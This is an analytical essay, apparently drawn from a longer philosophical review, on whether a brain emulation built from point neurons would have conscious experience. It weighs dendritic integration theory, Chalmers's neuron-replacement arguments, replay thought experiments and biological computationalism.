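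Suzuki and Aru set this debate aside without trying to refute the evidence, replying that there are several levels of consciousness and that at least some types probably involve the cortex. This reply narrows the theory, which would then cover the richer kinds of mammalian experience but not what consciousness in general requires. Suzuki and Aru also accept that the hypothesis may be wrong, and they see its experimental testability as an advantage over more abstract theories.

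Proponents of AA are similarly cautious. Phillips, Bachmann and Storm wrote in 2018 that their grounds for linking apical function to consciousness were not conclusive, even together. Marvan and colleagues say direct evidence is extremely hard to get because it requires recording from separate parts of one neuron while the animal behaves. *Cellular psychology* adds that nobody knows how many pyramidal cells have a second point of integration. In the rat's visual cortex, only cells with a trunk at least about half a millimetre long can amplify this way. Human trunks tend to be longer, and some cells in layers 2 and 3 of the human cortex may also be able to. Phillips and colleagues also leave open whether birds and reptiles, which have no six-layered cortex, rely on cells of this kind.

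## The case that a point-neuron emulation would have no experience

If human consciousness depends on what apical dendrites do, a brain emulation that leaves them out seems bound to lack consciousness. Most of the argument's premises come from DIT, but the researchers who proposed DIT don't go as far as this conclusion.

### The argument and its premises

1. A human brain is conscious only while gated coupling links apical and somatic processing in many of its layer 5 pyramidal neurons.
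2. Coupling needs two sites in the same cell, each of which combines its own inputs before affecting the other.
3. A point neuron combines all its inputs at a single site.
4. An emulation with one point neuron in place of each pyramidal neuron therefore contains no coupling.
5. An emulation needs whatever the brain needs to be conscious, and nothing else in it can take the place of coupling.

If all five are true, the emulation has no experience.

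Premise 1 is DIT's central claim. Closer To Truth quotes a 2020 paper in which Suzuki and Larkum "hypothesize that this dendritic mechanism is required for conscious perception". In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) write that decoupling enough pyramidal neurons would switch consciousness off, though they don't say how many that would take. Premise 2 also comes from the theorists. Aru and colleagues (2019) describe two functionally distinct sites of integration, one in the soma and one near the top of the apical trunk.

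Premise 3 is true by definition, since a point neuron has only one voltage. Pastorelli and colleagues say they built their two-compartment model partly because a single-compartment neuron cannot describe how a cell integrates apical with somatic information. Premise 4 follows from premises 2 and 3.

Premise 5 is not part of DIT. The theory is based on experiments with mammals, mainly rodents, and describes brains that contain pyramidal neurons. It could be right about all such brains and still leave open whether a different kind of system can be conscious without those neurons.

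### What the theorists say about artificial systems

Two of the researchers who developed DIT have also written about machine consciousness. *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience* (Aru, Larkum and Shine, 2023) concludes that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, are not conscious and probably won't be soon. One reason is that the text LLMs receive is very poor compared with what an animal's senses provide. Another is that their architecture lacks features that neuroscientists have linked to consciousness. The paper also suggests that consciousness may depend on the organization of living things, which must keep maintaining themselves to exist.

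Their argument about architecture comes closest to the case against point neurons. They point out that LLMs have no equivalent of two-compartment pyramidal neurons, and no central thalamus, global workspace or arousal system. They write that mammalian consciousness depends on very specific architectural principles, "more than simple connections between integrate-and-fire neurons". This suggests that a network of point neurons would not be enough, but the phrase leaves unclear whether the neurons or their connections are too simple.

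Of the architectural features that LLMs lack, a point-neuron brain emulation would lack only two-compartment neurons. It would include copies of the thalamus, the arousal systems and the loops between cortical areas, and engineers could connect it to cameras or a simulated body.

Aru, Larkum and Shine also make a more general point that does apply to emulations. AI algorithms may capture what happens in circuits and large networks, but they do not simulate processes inside neurons. For example, artificial networks usually lack the metabotropic receptors that control coupling. Omitting these processes is reasonable if consciousness arises from interactions between neurons, but nobody knows whether it does. If consciousness also depends on processes inside neurons, a model that omits them may not be conscious.

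The three authors ask readers to consider that consciousness could in principle be implemented artificially, but only with more computational detail than present AI systems have, and perhaps more than future ones will have. They say they are not arguing that only a mammalian brain can be conscious, that only living things can, or that software can never capture consciousness. Their suggestion is a reason to doubt that a point-neuron emulation would have experience, but it is far from enough to establish premise 5.

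### Three meanings of "requires"

The claim that consciousness requires coupling can mean that coupling switches on another process, which is the conscious one. Suzuki and Aru often write this way. They call the metabotropic receptors in apical dendrites "the switch of consciousness" and say that coupling lets activity spread through the thalamocortical loops, producing the global brain dynamics associated with consciousness.

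If coupling only switches on the global dynamics, an emulation could do without it as long as something else produced them. The missing dendrites might still prevent this. For instance, point neurons that send single spikes where the brain sends bursts could fail to drive the thalamus. But engineers could check by running the emulation and comparing its large-scale activity with a brain's. If the two matched, the lack of dendrites would be no further reason to deny that the emulation has experience.

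A stronger claim is that coupling is part of what a conscious state is. Aru and others should be read this way when they suggest that consciousness may be "synonymous with" the integration of two streams of information in layer 5 cells. On this reading, a point-neuron emulation would lack experience even if every spike and every large-scale pattern matched the brain's. Premises 1 to 4 lead almost directly to the conclusion only under this stronger claim. The part of premise 5 still in question is whether the integration has to happen inside a single cell.

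DIT leaves open which of these two readings is correct. Gidon and colleagues imagine recording every output spike in a woman's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button to report it. Electrodes at the cell bodies then make the same neurons fire the same spikes at the same times, overriding all their other inputs, and she presses the button again. The apical dendrites helped shape the recorded spikes, but the electrodes bypass them during the replay. Whether she sees green the second time depends on whether the apical dendrite itself has to cause the firing or the firing is enough, and Gidon and colleagues write that DIT is "agnostic" about this. DIT therefore also leaves open whether an emulation that produces the right spikes without dendrites would have experience.

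The third possibility is that coupling determines what a person is conscious of. The emulation might then be conscious, but of the wrong things. A point neuron that responds to dogs would add input from the eyes to input from the person's expectations, so a faint glimpse combined with a strong expectation could produce the same firing as a clear view. The emulated person might have trouble telling seeing from imagining. Aru and colleagues argued in 2019 that the state of consciousness never occurs without contents. If they are right, and if only coupling can select contents, the emulation would not be conscious at all.

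### Whether a point neuron counts as coupled

Premise 4 is that a point-neuron emulation contains no coupling. But Suzuki and Aru define coupling as the degree to which dendritic activity gets through to the soma, which seems to imply the opposite. In a point neuron, apical input goes straight into the one voltage that triggers spikes, so nothing can weaken it on the way. The two-compartment equations give the same result, since the model turns into a point neuron as the conductance between its compartments becomes very large. A point neuron would then always be coupled, and the emulation would meet DIT's condition at every moment, including during simulated deep sleep.

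One could also argue that a point neuron is always decoupled. Pastorelli and colleagues tuned their two-compartment neuron so that it fires much like a standard point neuron when it receives current only at the soma. A point neuron thus behaves like a pyramidal cell whose apical dendrite contributes nothing, and it never produces a calcium spike.

Both answers are partly right because "coupling" covers several operations. A cell can pass apical input on to its output, it can multiply its response to basal input by the apical input, and it can shut apical input off. Let $B$ be the strength of the basal input and $A$ the strength of the apical input, in arbitrary units. A simple rule for each operation is:

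$$r_{pass} = B + A, \qquad r_{multiply} = B\left(1 + \frac{A}{10}\right), \qquad r_{shut} = B$$

The table applies these rules to two combinations of inputs that have the same total.

| Operation | $B = 10$, $A = 10$ | $B = 15$, $A = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Passing apical input on | 20 | 20 |
| Multiplying basal input by it | 20 | 22.5 |
| Shutting it off | 10 | 15 |

A point neuron responds only to the total of its inputs, so it passes apical input on and cannot shut it off. Suppose it receives 10 units of basal input and 10 of apical input in one case, and 15 of basal and 5 of apical in another. To shut off the apical input, it would have to respond with 10 in the first case and 15 in the second. But the total is 20 in both, so it responds the same way to each, whatever its threshold or firing curve.

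The model of Pastorelli and colleagues shows the same limit. To imitate deep sleep, they made the neuron tire faster after each spike, lowered its resting voltages and cut the conductance between its compartments to 30 percent of the waking value. Its maximum firing rate fell from about 80 spikes per second to about 12. A point neuron also has a resting voltage and can tire after spikes, so a modeller can make it fire less during simulated sleep. But these changes weaken its response to basal and apical input alike. Only the conductance between compartments acts specifically on apical input, and a point neuron has no such conductance. A modeller could instead turn down all the apical synapses, but the emulation would then have to store which synapses are apical outside the neuron's voltage equation.

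Multiplication is less clear-cut, because if a point neuron's firing rate rises exponentially with its total input, adding apical input multiplies the rate ($e^{B+A} = e^B \times e^A$). Point neurons can also detect when contextual and sensory input coincide. Pastorelli and colleagues mention learning models that do this, although the modellers had to calibrate the two currents precisely. In all these cases, extra basal input of the same strength would have had exactly the same effect. A summing unit therefore lacks a form of amplification that only apical input can produce.

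A point neuron is always coupled if coupling means passing on apical input. But if coupling is a relation between two sites, a point neuron is neither coupled nor decoupled, because it has only one site. A defender of premise 4 has to use the second meaning and explain why having two separate sites matters, given that apical input affects the output either way.

The missing gate is a weak answer to that question. In DIT, the gate explains how a brain loses consciousness. A waking brain's gates are open, as they would be if they could not close. An emulation without gates might be unable to lose consciousness the way anesthetized brains do, but it does not follow that it would be unconscious while awake.

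The gate could matter to a waking brain only if experience depends on what the brain could have done as well as on what it does. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, tested the consequences of that idea on a simulated brain of five single-compartment neurons. Green light made all five fire, while red or blue light made only one fire. They recorded the response to green, then attached a device to each neuron that injected current only when the neuron's voltage departed from the recording. When they presented green again, the network ran as before and the devices injected nothing. When they presented red, the devices forced the network to repeat its response to green.

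Under green light, the devices left the network's activity unchanged and removed only its ability to respond differently to other colours. Gidon and colleagues argue that if consciousness is a matter of computation, losing that ability should alter the network's experience. They find it paradoxical that a device could alter experience while doing nothing. Anyone who agrees should also doubt that a waking brain loses experience because its gates cannot close. The case against the emulation then has to rest on the missing form of amplification.

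### Why normal behaviour would not settle the matter

An emulation made only from the brain's wiring and point neurons might well behave abnormally. Suppose engineers adjust it until every model neuron fires whenever its biological counterpart would. Muscles respond to spikes regardless of what produced them, so the emulation would speak and act as the original person would, and would say yes if asked whether it sees green.

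That answer would be no evidence of experience. An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first, and here it is equally likely under both:

$$\frac{P(\text{says yes} \mid \text{experience})}{P(\text{says yes} \mid \text{no experience})} \approx 1$$

The engineers chose the spikes that produce the word "yes", so the emulation says it whether or not it sees anything. Likewise, in the replay experiment, electrodes drive the woman's motor neurons, so her finger would press the button even if she saw nothing.

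Aru, Larkum and Shine similarly argue that LLMs mimic signs of consciousness in the human language they were trained on. The neuroscientist Anil Seth goes further. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), he holds that copying the behaviour or computations that go with consciousness does not by itself show that a machine experiences anything.

Reports from an emulation that nobody had tuned to match the brain's output would be more informative. If engineers copied only the wiring and synaptic strengths, and the emulation started asking why it has experiences, this would show that such remarks can arise without apical dendrites. It would not prove that the emulation was conscious, but DIT's defenders would have to explain why a system without the supposed basis of experience talks about experience.

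It also matters how the engineers matched the spikes. Replaying a recording would match the neuron only on the occasion recorded. A replacement that matched a pyramidal neuron in every situation would sometimes have to respond differently to two combinations of inputs with the same total, which a single summing unit cannot do. The engineers would have to add units, or synapses whose strengths change from moment to moment, to track apical input separately. The emulation might still consist entirely of point neurons, but some of them would be performing the dendrite's function, and a defender of premise 5 would have to explain why that does not count.

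## The case that any system doing the dendrite's job would keep experience

Functionalism is the view that mental states depend on how a system's parts respond to inputs and affect one another, not on what the parts are made of. A functionalist can accept that human consciousness needs coupling but reject premise 5, the claim that nothing else in an emulation can take coupling's place. On this view, if a group of point neurons did the apical dendrite's job, an emulation built from such groups would have whatever the dendrite contributes to experience.

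The functionalist case applies to emulations that use extra units, or something equivalent, to do what the dendrite did. It does not cover an emulation that replaces each pyramidal cell with a single point neuron, because nothing in that emulation does the dendrite's job.

### The job and the part that does it

Philosophers distinguish a role from its realiser, the thing that fills the role. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel give the example of a computer's hard drive, whose role is long-term storage and which can be magnetic, optical or solid-state. Removing a magnetic disk would stop the computer from working, but this would show only that the computer needs storage. Someone who had only ever seen magnetic drives might wrongly take it as evidence that computers need magnetic disks.

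Experiments on dendrites have the same limitation. When a drug decouples pyramidal cells, the dendrite stops working and nothing else does its job. If the animal then loses consciousness, the result fits equally well with the theory that consciousness depends on the job and the theory that it depends on the cell.

AA reads more naturally as a theory of the dendrite's role. Marvan and colleagues conclude that apical dendrites provide a mechanism for the "context-sensitive selective amplification that is a cardinal prerequisite of conscious perception". Here the prerequisite is amplification, which the dendrite supplies. The formal definition of amplification they cite refers only to inputs and outputs, not to cells. However, they present AA as a cellular theory and expect the same type of cellular process in every sense, from vision to touch.

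DIT's proponents call coupling a switch, which is a role that another part could fill. But they also suggest that consciousness may be synonymous with integration in layer 5 cells, which is much harder to read as describing such a role, and Suzuki and Aru write that consciousness "will eventually need to be explained with neurobiological terms".

In a healthy mammal, the dendrite's role and the cell that performs it always occur together, so the theorists have not needed to say which of them experience depends on. An emulation that performed the role would do so without the cell.

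### Chalmers's replacement argument

The best-known argument that experience doesn't depend on what physically does the job is a thought experiment about replacing a brain piece by piece. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described such a replacement in 1980, and the philosopher David Chalmers developed it in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) to defend a principle he calls organizational invariance. According to this principle, any two systems with the same functional organization, at a fine enough grain, have the same kind of experiences. A functional organization consists of a set of components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which those states depend on one another and on inputs. Chalmers considers the grain fine enough if it determines everything the system is disposed to do, and he thinks the level of neurons probably suffices in the brain.

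Suppose the principle is false, and a silicon copy of a person has the same organization but no experience. Surgeons could turn the person into the copy by replacing neurons, one at a time, with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. The person's behaviour would never change, but their experience would have to either vanish suddenly or fade along the way.

If experience vanished suddenly, replacing one neuron would eliminate a rich field of experience, and swapping the neuron back would restore it. Chalmers considers such a jump unlike anything else in the laws of nature. If experience faded gradually, someone halfway through the replacement, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would have only a faint version of it. At a basketball game, Joe talks about the bright red uniforms but sees a tepid pink. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only a twinge. Joe reasons as well as anyone, yet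 he is wrong about almost everything he experiences and has no way to find out. Chalmers finds it far more plausible that Joe's experience never faded.

The philosopher John Searle imagined another outcome, in which the patient realizes that he is going blind but hears his own voice report a red object. Chalmers replies that this realization would need some physical basis. But the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, and it would be strange to suppose that the chips produced the patient's horror at going blind.

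Chalmers's second scenario, dancing qualia, is about how experiences feel, which philosophers call their qualia. Surgeons install a silicon copy of one neural circuit next to the original, with a switch between them. If the silicon circuit produced blue where the neurons produced red, flipping the switch would change the colour the person experienced when looking at an apple, but the person would notice nothing. Chalmers limits the swapped circuit to about a tenth of the system to avoid the objection that the switch creates a new person. In 1995 he thought this the more powerful argument, but Mogensen (2024) reports in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers now prefers the one about fading qualia.

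Chalmers aims to show how implausible it would be for experience to fade or dance without the subject noticing. He doesn't intend either scenario as a proof, since an opponent can accept that this would happen.

### Replacing parts of one cell

Chalmers mentions in passing that the experiment could also be run inside a neuron. It might go as follows for a layer 5 pyramidal cell in an awake person's visual cortex.

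1. Surgeons replace the apical dendrite with a chip. Sensors detect the signals arriving at the tuft, the surrounding neuromodulators and every output spike travelling up from the soma. The chip calculates the current that the dendrite would have sent down the trunk and injects it, so the soma fires the same single spikes and bursts as before.
2. The surgeons replace the rest of the cell with a second chip, which exchanges the same currents with the first and sends the same output to other cells.
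3. They replace both chips with a small circuit of point neurons. Some units add up the apical input, others add up the basal input, and the rest let the apical total strengthen the response to the basal one. The circuit's inputs and outputs match the original cell's.
4. They do the same to every other layer 5 cell, and eventually to the whole brain.

Anyone who thinks that the final brain has no experience has to say what went wrong and when.

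One could object at step 1 that experience requires a living dendrite. That step removes only the biological material. There are still two sites of integration, apical input still affects the soma, and the chip can still cut the connection as an anesthetic would. Schwitzgebel's *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* describes a general view of this kind, on which a system could match the broad functions of a conscious animal but lack some low-level process that consciousness requires.

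Chalmers's scenarios are a problem for this objection. If it were right, and surgeons installed a switch between natural and artificial dendrites in the cells that respond to colour, the apple's redness could come and go without the person noticing. The objection would also rule out experience in a detailed multicompartment model, which contains no living dendrite either, so a point-neuron emulation's lack of experience would have nothing to do with its being made of point neurons.

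Step 3 is the only step open to an objection specific to point neurons. It splits the apical and basal sites, which had exchanged a continuous current within one unit, into separate units that communicate by spikes. A critic could insist that integration has to happen within a single unit, but would then have to explain why a boundary around the two sites matters to experience when it makes no difference to the output. Marvan and colleagues explain that the two sites should be distinct because context would otherwise corrupt the message, but this is no reason for them to share a cell. A single cell may well do the job with fewer parts and less energy, which would explain why brains use dendrites without showing that experience needs them.

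A critic who first objects at step 4 can say that replacing enough cells does harm even though replacing one does not. This fits DIT, in which no single cell is indispensable. It also raises the case of Joe, whose brain is half replaced.

Mogensen offers critics a way to avoid saying that Joe's experience has faded. If consciousness is a brain-wide pattern of activity in living tissue, then as chips replace more of Joe's brain, it becomes less clear whether the pattern still counts as brain activity. There may then be no fact about whether Joe still has the original, vivid experience, but he definitely never has a different one, such as seeing pink while calling it red.

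If surgeons begin with all the cells that carry visual information, one would naturally expect Joe to lose his sight but keep his hearing, and so to be blind without noticing. To avoid this, Mogensen has to assume that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole, and he considers having to assume this the greatest weakness of his reply. DIT could perhaps accommodate the assumption, because its loops through the thalamus connect distant areas. AA is harder to reconcile with it, because in AA amplification takes place separately in each sensory area and helps make that area's contents conscious.

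### How closely the replacement must match

All of this assumes that a chip or circuit can do what a neuron does. Godfrey-Smith (2023) argues in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* that no system built from different hardware can be a perfect functional duplicate, because functional similarity comes in degrees. One replacement might respond a millisecond late, and another might slightly change how two processes line up in time. These differences would add up over a whole brain and alter behaviour in small ways, so he sees no reason to assume that experience would stay the same.

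Chalmers answers that neurons are noisy, so a replacement only has to stay within the range of responses the original might have given. Godfrey-Smith replies that neurons also change as they work, so comparing single responses misses differences that compound over time.

The narrow timing window that Larkum and colleagues found indicates roughly how much precision the apical dendrite's job needs. A chip that ran one millisecond late would probably produce most of the same bursts, while one that ran 10 milliseconds late would miss many. Godfrey-Smith's argument shows that even the more precise chip would not be an exact copy, but it doesn't show that the copy would lack experience. By his own account, a conscious process that lasts a millisecond longer makes only a tiny difference to experience. Many such differences could add up to altered or faded experience, but inexactness alone gives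 no reason to expect fading.

Deciding which features have to match is harder. The replacement in step 3 matches the cell's inputs and output spikes. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, points out that the relevant functional unit may sometimes be a dendrite or group of dendrites, because local dendritic spikes can release transmitter nearby while rarely affecting the cell body. A copy that matched only the spikes in the axon would omit those signals. Cao also suggests counting changes inside a unit as part of its output, since they affect how it responds later. For example, apical input can strengthen a synapse without making the cell fire, and a brief test of the copy's spikes would not reveal whether the copy had changed in the same way.

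Engineers could copy these effects too, but the list of things to copy has no obvious end. Neurons also respond to nitric oxide, a gas that diffuses between cells, and to chemicals released by glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells.

A copy might also produce the right output in the wrong way. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025), which Aru co-wrote, distinguishes the function a system computes from the method it uses. Two programs can sort the same list, one by repeatedly swapping neighbours and the other by merging shorter sorted lists. Similarly, a replacement could match a pyramidal cell's spikes by amplifying basal input or by looking up each response in an enormous table. If experience depends on the method, only the first might preserve it. This would still be a functionalist view, but matching spikes would not be enough to preserve experience.

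Chalmers chooses the level of detail that is just fine enough to determine what a system is disposed to do. He argues that a change below this level would leave the person's judgments as they were, and he finds it implausible that experience could change so much without the person being able to notice. The philosopher Ned Block objects that this begs the question, since the dispute is about whether experience can change while behaviour stays the same. Mogensen reports that Block also denies that Joe is a healthy reasoner, on the grounds that the processes Joe uses to examine his own experience are malfunctioning.

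Without the assumption about noticing, the replacement argument does not establish which grain matters. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, similarly argue that any abstract formal description is compatible with many grains and so cannot show which one matters. They propose identifying the grain from the system's own dynamics, by studying how its parts respond to interventions. This would rule out organization that exists only in an observer's labels, but they acknowledge that it would not show which of the remaining structures matter for experience.

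DIT suggests an intermediate grain, at which the apical and somatic sites have separate states and affect each other. A point-neuron circuit with units for each site could match a cell at this grain, but a lookup table could not. The evidence for DIT does not rule out a finer grain, such as that of individual branches or receptors. But as Pober and Schwitzgebel note, the more finely one specifies a property, the fewer things can have it. Fewer objects can be moulded plastic corkscrews in one exact configuration than can be corkscrews of any kind. At a fine enough grain, only a pyramidal cell can do a pyramidal cell's job, and functionalism then leads to the same conclusion as the view that the cell itself is what matters.

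Pober and Schwitzgebel accept that a different material is unlikely to duplicate human cognitive function exactly, and is therefore unlikely to support humanlike consciousness. They deny that this rules out other kinds of consciousness. If they are right, an emulation that only roughly matched a brain might have experiences unlike the original person's, rather than none.

### Getting the spikes right by replay

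Pylyshyn's chips preserve how neurons affect one another but discard the biology. In their replay experiment, Gidon and colleagues keep the woman's own neurons but drive them with electrodes, so that the neurons no longer cause one another to fire, and ask whether she still sees green.

Gidon and colleagues then add two manipulations for readers who think she does. First, the experimenters use light to block transmission at every synapse in her brain, but the neurons fire as before because the electrodes control them. Next, surgeons cut out her visual cortex, keep it alive and continue the replay in both pieces. Further cuts would eventually leave scattered neurons, each firing on schedule. For each stage, the table shows what follows if her experience ends there, and what this would mean for a point-neuron emulation that produces the right spikes.

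| When experience ends | What experience needs | Point-neuron emulation |
|---|---|---|
| During the first replay | something besides spikes, such as neurons causing one another to fire | might have experience if its units affect one another in the right way |
| When light blocks the synapses | chemical processes at synapses | would have no experience |
| When surgeons remove the visual cortex | the brain's physical layout, perhaps because of its electromagnetic field | would have no experience unless its hardware reproduced what matters |
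| Never | only the spikes | would have experience |

The last answer is the most favourable to point neurons and the hardest to believe, because it implies that neurons scattered across the world could together see green. But Gidon and colleagues point out that a heart would still pump blood if electrodes replayed the activity of its muscle cells, whether or not the cells affected one another. Anyone who thinks that replaying neurons' activity removes experience has to explain why consciousness differs from pumping. If the apical dendrite's only job is to help produce the right spikes, the replay produces those spikes too.

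A functionalist can reply that the dendrite's job is to respond to context, and that a replay responds to nothing. If the light turned red, the woman's neurons would go on repeating their response to green, whereas a working circuit of point neurons would respond to the change. The functionalist can therefore deny that she sees green during the replay and still attribute experience to the emulation. A defender of dendrites can also deny that she sees green, but for a different reason, which is that her apical dendrites no longer affect what her cells do, and could still deny that the emulation has experience.

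The functionalist's reply leads to a puzzle that Gidon and colleagues raised in 2025 with their idle devices, which removed a network's ability to respond differently without changing anything it did. Campero and colleagues explain the problem as one where computation depends on what a system would have done in other circumstances, while consciousness seems to depend on what it actually does. They classify this as a challenge to computational functionalism that does not by itself rule out consciousness in digital systems.

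One possible reply is that experience depends on what actually causes what. The neurons still make one another fire while the devices are idle, so experience could continue, but it could stop when electrodes force the neurons to fire, because that breaks the causal links between them. On this view, a recording of the right spikes would not be enough for experience, but a circuit in which apical units actually strengthen the response to basal input might be. Simulated neurons would still have to cause one another to fire in the relevant sense, and the same condition would apply to a simulation with detailed dendrites.

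## The case that no digital neuron model would be enough

Most criticisms of point neurons suggest adding dendrites to the model to restore whatever they contributed. According to biological computationalism, this would not work on a conventional computer, because even a simulation with thousands of compartments per cell would run on a machine that computes in a fundamentally different way from a brain.

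Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru, one of the founders of DIT, proposed this view in 2026 and summarized it in *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (Research in Estonia, 2026). They place it between two older positions. Computational functionalism holds that the right information processing produces consciousness on any hardware, and biological naturalism holds that consciousness depends on distinctive properties of living brains and bodies. Milinkovic and Aru agree with functionalists that the brain computes, but they think its kind of computation cannot be separated from its physical workings.

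### Continuous and discrete dynamics

Their first claim is that the brain's computation is hybrid, combining discrete output spikes with continuously varying voltages and chemical concentrations. These voltages and concentrations determine when a cell fires, and each spike changes them. In a talk on the same work, *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, Milinkovic adds that some neurons never spike. Their smooth voltage changes can carry more information per second than a train of spikes while using less energy. Neurons also produce electric fields that make their neighbours more or less ready to fire, without any synapse between them.

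Dendrites are Milinkovic's main example inside a single cell. Many synapses sit on spines, tiny protrusions that process a signal electrically and chemically before it reaches the branch. The branch can produce its own spikes, and its response depends on the order in which inputs arrive, so it keeps some record of the recent past. He contrasts this with artificial neural networks, whose units just sum their weighted inputs.

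A detailed compartment model has many of these features too. It combines continuous voltages with discrete spikes, and its branches can respond to the order of their inputs. But Milinkovic argues that a digital computer only approximates continuity, whereas a brain actually has it. The computer advances the model's equations in small steps. For a leaky neuron without input, whose voltage is $u$ above rest, the simplest method is:

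$$u_{n+1} = u_n\left(1 - \frac{\Delta t}{\tau}\right)$$

With a time constant $\tau$ of 20 milliseconds, the exact solution falls to 36.79 percent of its starting value in 20 milliseconds. The computed value depends on the step length, $\Delta t$.

| Step | Voltage left after 20 ms |
|---|---|
| 1 ms | 35.85% |
| 0.1 ms | 36.70% |
| 0.01 ms | 36.78% |
| Exact solution | 36.79% |

Shorter steps can make the error arbitrarily small, but with this method they never remove it. The remaining error hardly matters for one decaying voltage, but in a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. If an error grew tenfold every second, making the initial error a thousand times smaller would delay the divergence by only three seconds. A digital copy of a chaotic brain would therefore drift from the original's exact course, however many compartments it had.

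Campero and colleagues describe a more radical worry, that consciousness might depend on processes no digital computer can compute. The mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that some differential equations have uncomputable solutions, but nobody knows whether the brain does anything of this kind, or whether consciousness would need it.

Dror, Bergerbest and Salti (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness*, report a related argument by Buonomano that consciousness unfolds in continuous time, while a digital computation can stop midway and resume without affecting its result. Engineers could make an emulation run in real time, so Campero and colleagues treat physical time as a constraint that doesn't rule out digital consciousness. But the emulation would still proceed in discrete steps, which Buonomano thinks cannot support the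 felt flow of time.

### Scales that cannot be separated

Milinkovic and Aru's second claim is that the brain lacks the scale separation that lets a computer program run the same way on different circuits. They argue that ion channels, dendrites, circuits and whole-brain rhythms affect one another, and that changing the mechanism at one scale changes the computation itself. If they are right, an emulator could not safely leave out fine detail.

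Milinkovic supports this with dynamical independence, a measure that Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth developed. It tests whether fine-grained brain activity helps predict a coarser summary of that activity, beyond what the summary's past predicts. The more it helps, the more tightly the two scales are integrated. Milinkovic and his colleagues found more integration in wakefulness than in deep sleep or under the anesthetics propofol and xenon. Ketamine sometimes preserved or increased integration.

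The measure doesn't simply track experience, though. Integration was also lower in REM sleep, when people often dream, and in most frequency bands it was lower under the psychedelic 5-MeO-DMT than in ordinary wakefulness. The measure uses only the recorded activity, so a digital emulation that reproduced a brain's activity would get the same score as the brain.

Inseparable scales also need not be a problem for digital emulation as such. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) point out that a theory about relations between scales can be stated at the finest level it mentions. Engineers could likewise simulate the ion channels, which would produce dendritic spikes and brain rhythms, and the rhythms would act back on the channels. The simulation would need enormous computing power, but it would include all the relations between the scales.

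Milinkovic and Aru therefore need a stronger claim, which is that "the algorithm is the substrate". Simulated channels and rhythms affect each other, but neither depends on which transistors hold the numbers. The program remains separate from the machine, and adding compartments to the neuron model would only make the program longer.

### Energy limits

The third claim is that the brain's shortage of energy shapes what it computes. According to Milinkovic, cells tune their ion channels to save ATP, the molecule that supplies their energy. Some neurons, for instance, adjust their potassium channels instead of adding the sodium channels that would let them fire faster. Keeping processes at different scales separate would also use too much energy, so evolution reused the same tissue for them.

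The talk lists a slightly different third feature, which Milinkovic and Aru call dynamico-structural co-determination. Activity and physical structure keep reshaping each other, as when the demand for signalling changes a cell's channels, which then alter its later signals. In this version, energy limits drive the other features.

An energy shortage could explain why brains came to be organized this way even if experience doesn't require a shortage. An emulation could copy that organization, and it could even track each simulated cell's ATP and slow the cell's firing when ATP ran low. The shortage would then affect the simulated activity but not the computer's own operation. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) offers a reason to think this is not enough. On its account, consciousness depends on how a whole living system maintains itself, so even wiring real neurons into a computer would not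 be enough to produce it. That condition is stricter than Milinkovic and Aru's, since a machine could face real energy limits without having to keep itself alive.

### Machines that might still be conscious

Milinkovic and Aru say a conscious machine would need a biological style of computation but not biological material, so they do not consider their argument "biology or nothing." Milinkovic suggests it might use neuromorphic chips (circuits built to work somewhat like neurons), fluids or physical fields. He adds that the three conditions are at best necessary, so a machine that met them all might still experience nothing.

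It is less clear how firmly the view rules out ordinary computers. Campero and colleagues distinguish between the claim that consciousness needs analog processing, which would make digital consciousness impossible, and the claim that biological organization is very complex, which makes it only unlikely. They classify the 2023 argument by Aru, Larkum and Shine as the second kind of claim. Milinkovic and Aru's view is the first kind if hybrid computation requires physical continuity. But Milinkovic says, more cautiously, that recovering the right organization without the biological features would be difficult or maybe impossible.

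### Holding both views

In DIT as first stated, coupling is the switch for consciousness. According to biological computationalism, no single scale has a privileged role. Aru has defended both views, and they are consistent if coupling is only a switch, since what it turns off could be the hybrid activity of the whole system. DIT's account of anesthesia already involves several scales, from molecules through dendrites to the loops with the thalamus.

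The two views conflict if consciousness is only the integration of two streams of input within layer 5 cells. In that case, a digital model with two compartments per cell and the right connections could have everything consciousness requires, even though its program is separate from its hardware.

Anyone who combines the views also gives up the special objection to point neurons, because a detailed multicompartment emulation on an ordinary computer would lack experience too. Adding dendrites might be necessary, but it would not produce experience unless the hardware also changed.

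### Whether the differences matter for consciousness

Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, accept for the sake of argument that brains have continuous dynamics that digital computers cannot copy exactly, but reply that computers can still capture the features that matter. The atmosphere is also continuous and chaotic, and although weather models soon depart from the actual weather, they still reproduce how hurricanes form, how large they grow and how fast they move. A chaotic system stays within a limited range of behavior, and a digital version can keep the same long-run patterns after it departs from the system's exact course.

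This answers the objection from chaos fairly well, since noise already keeps a living brain from following one exact path. A critic can still hold that physical continuity matters in itself, but the growth of small errors doesn't support that claim.

Klatzmann and Doerig also argue that to show that only biological systems can be conscious, a theorist has to find a feature that machines cannot have and that consciousness depends on. They think that experiments have linked dendritic integration to consciousness, but that nobody has shown that machines cannot implement the relevant part of it. Other biological features may be extremely hard to build into machines, but nobody has shown that consciousness depends on them.

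Combining DIT with biological computationalism does not close this gap. The dendrite experiments are evidence that coupling matters, and a two-compartment model can represent coupling. They don't show that coupling matters because it is physically continuous or because the brain's scales are inseparable.

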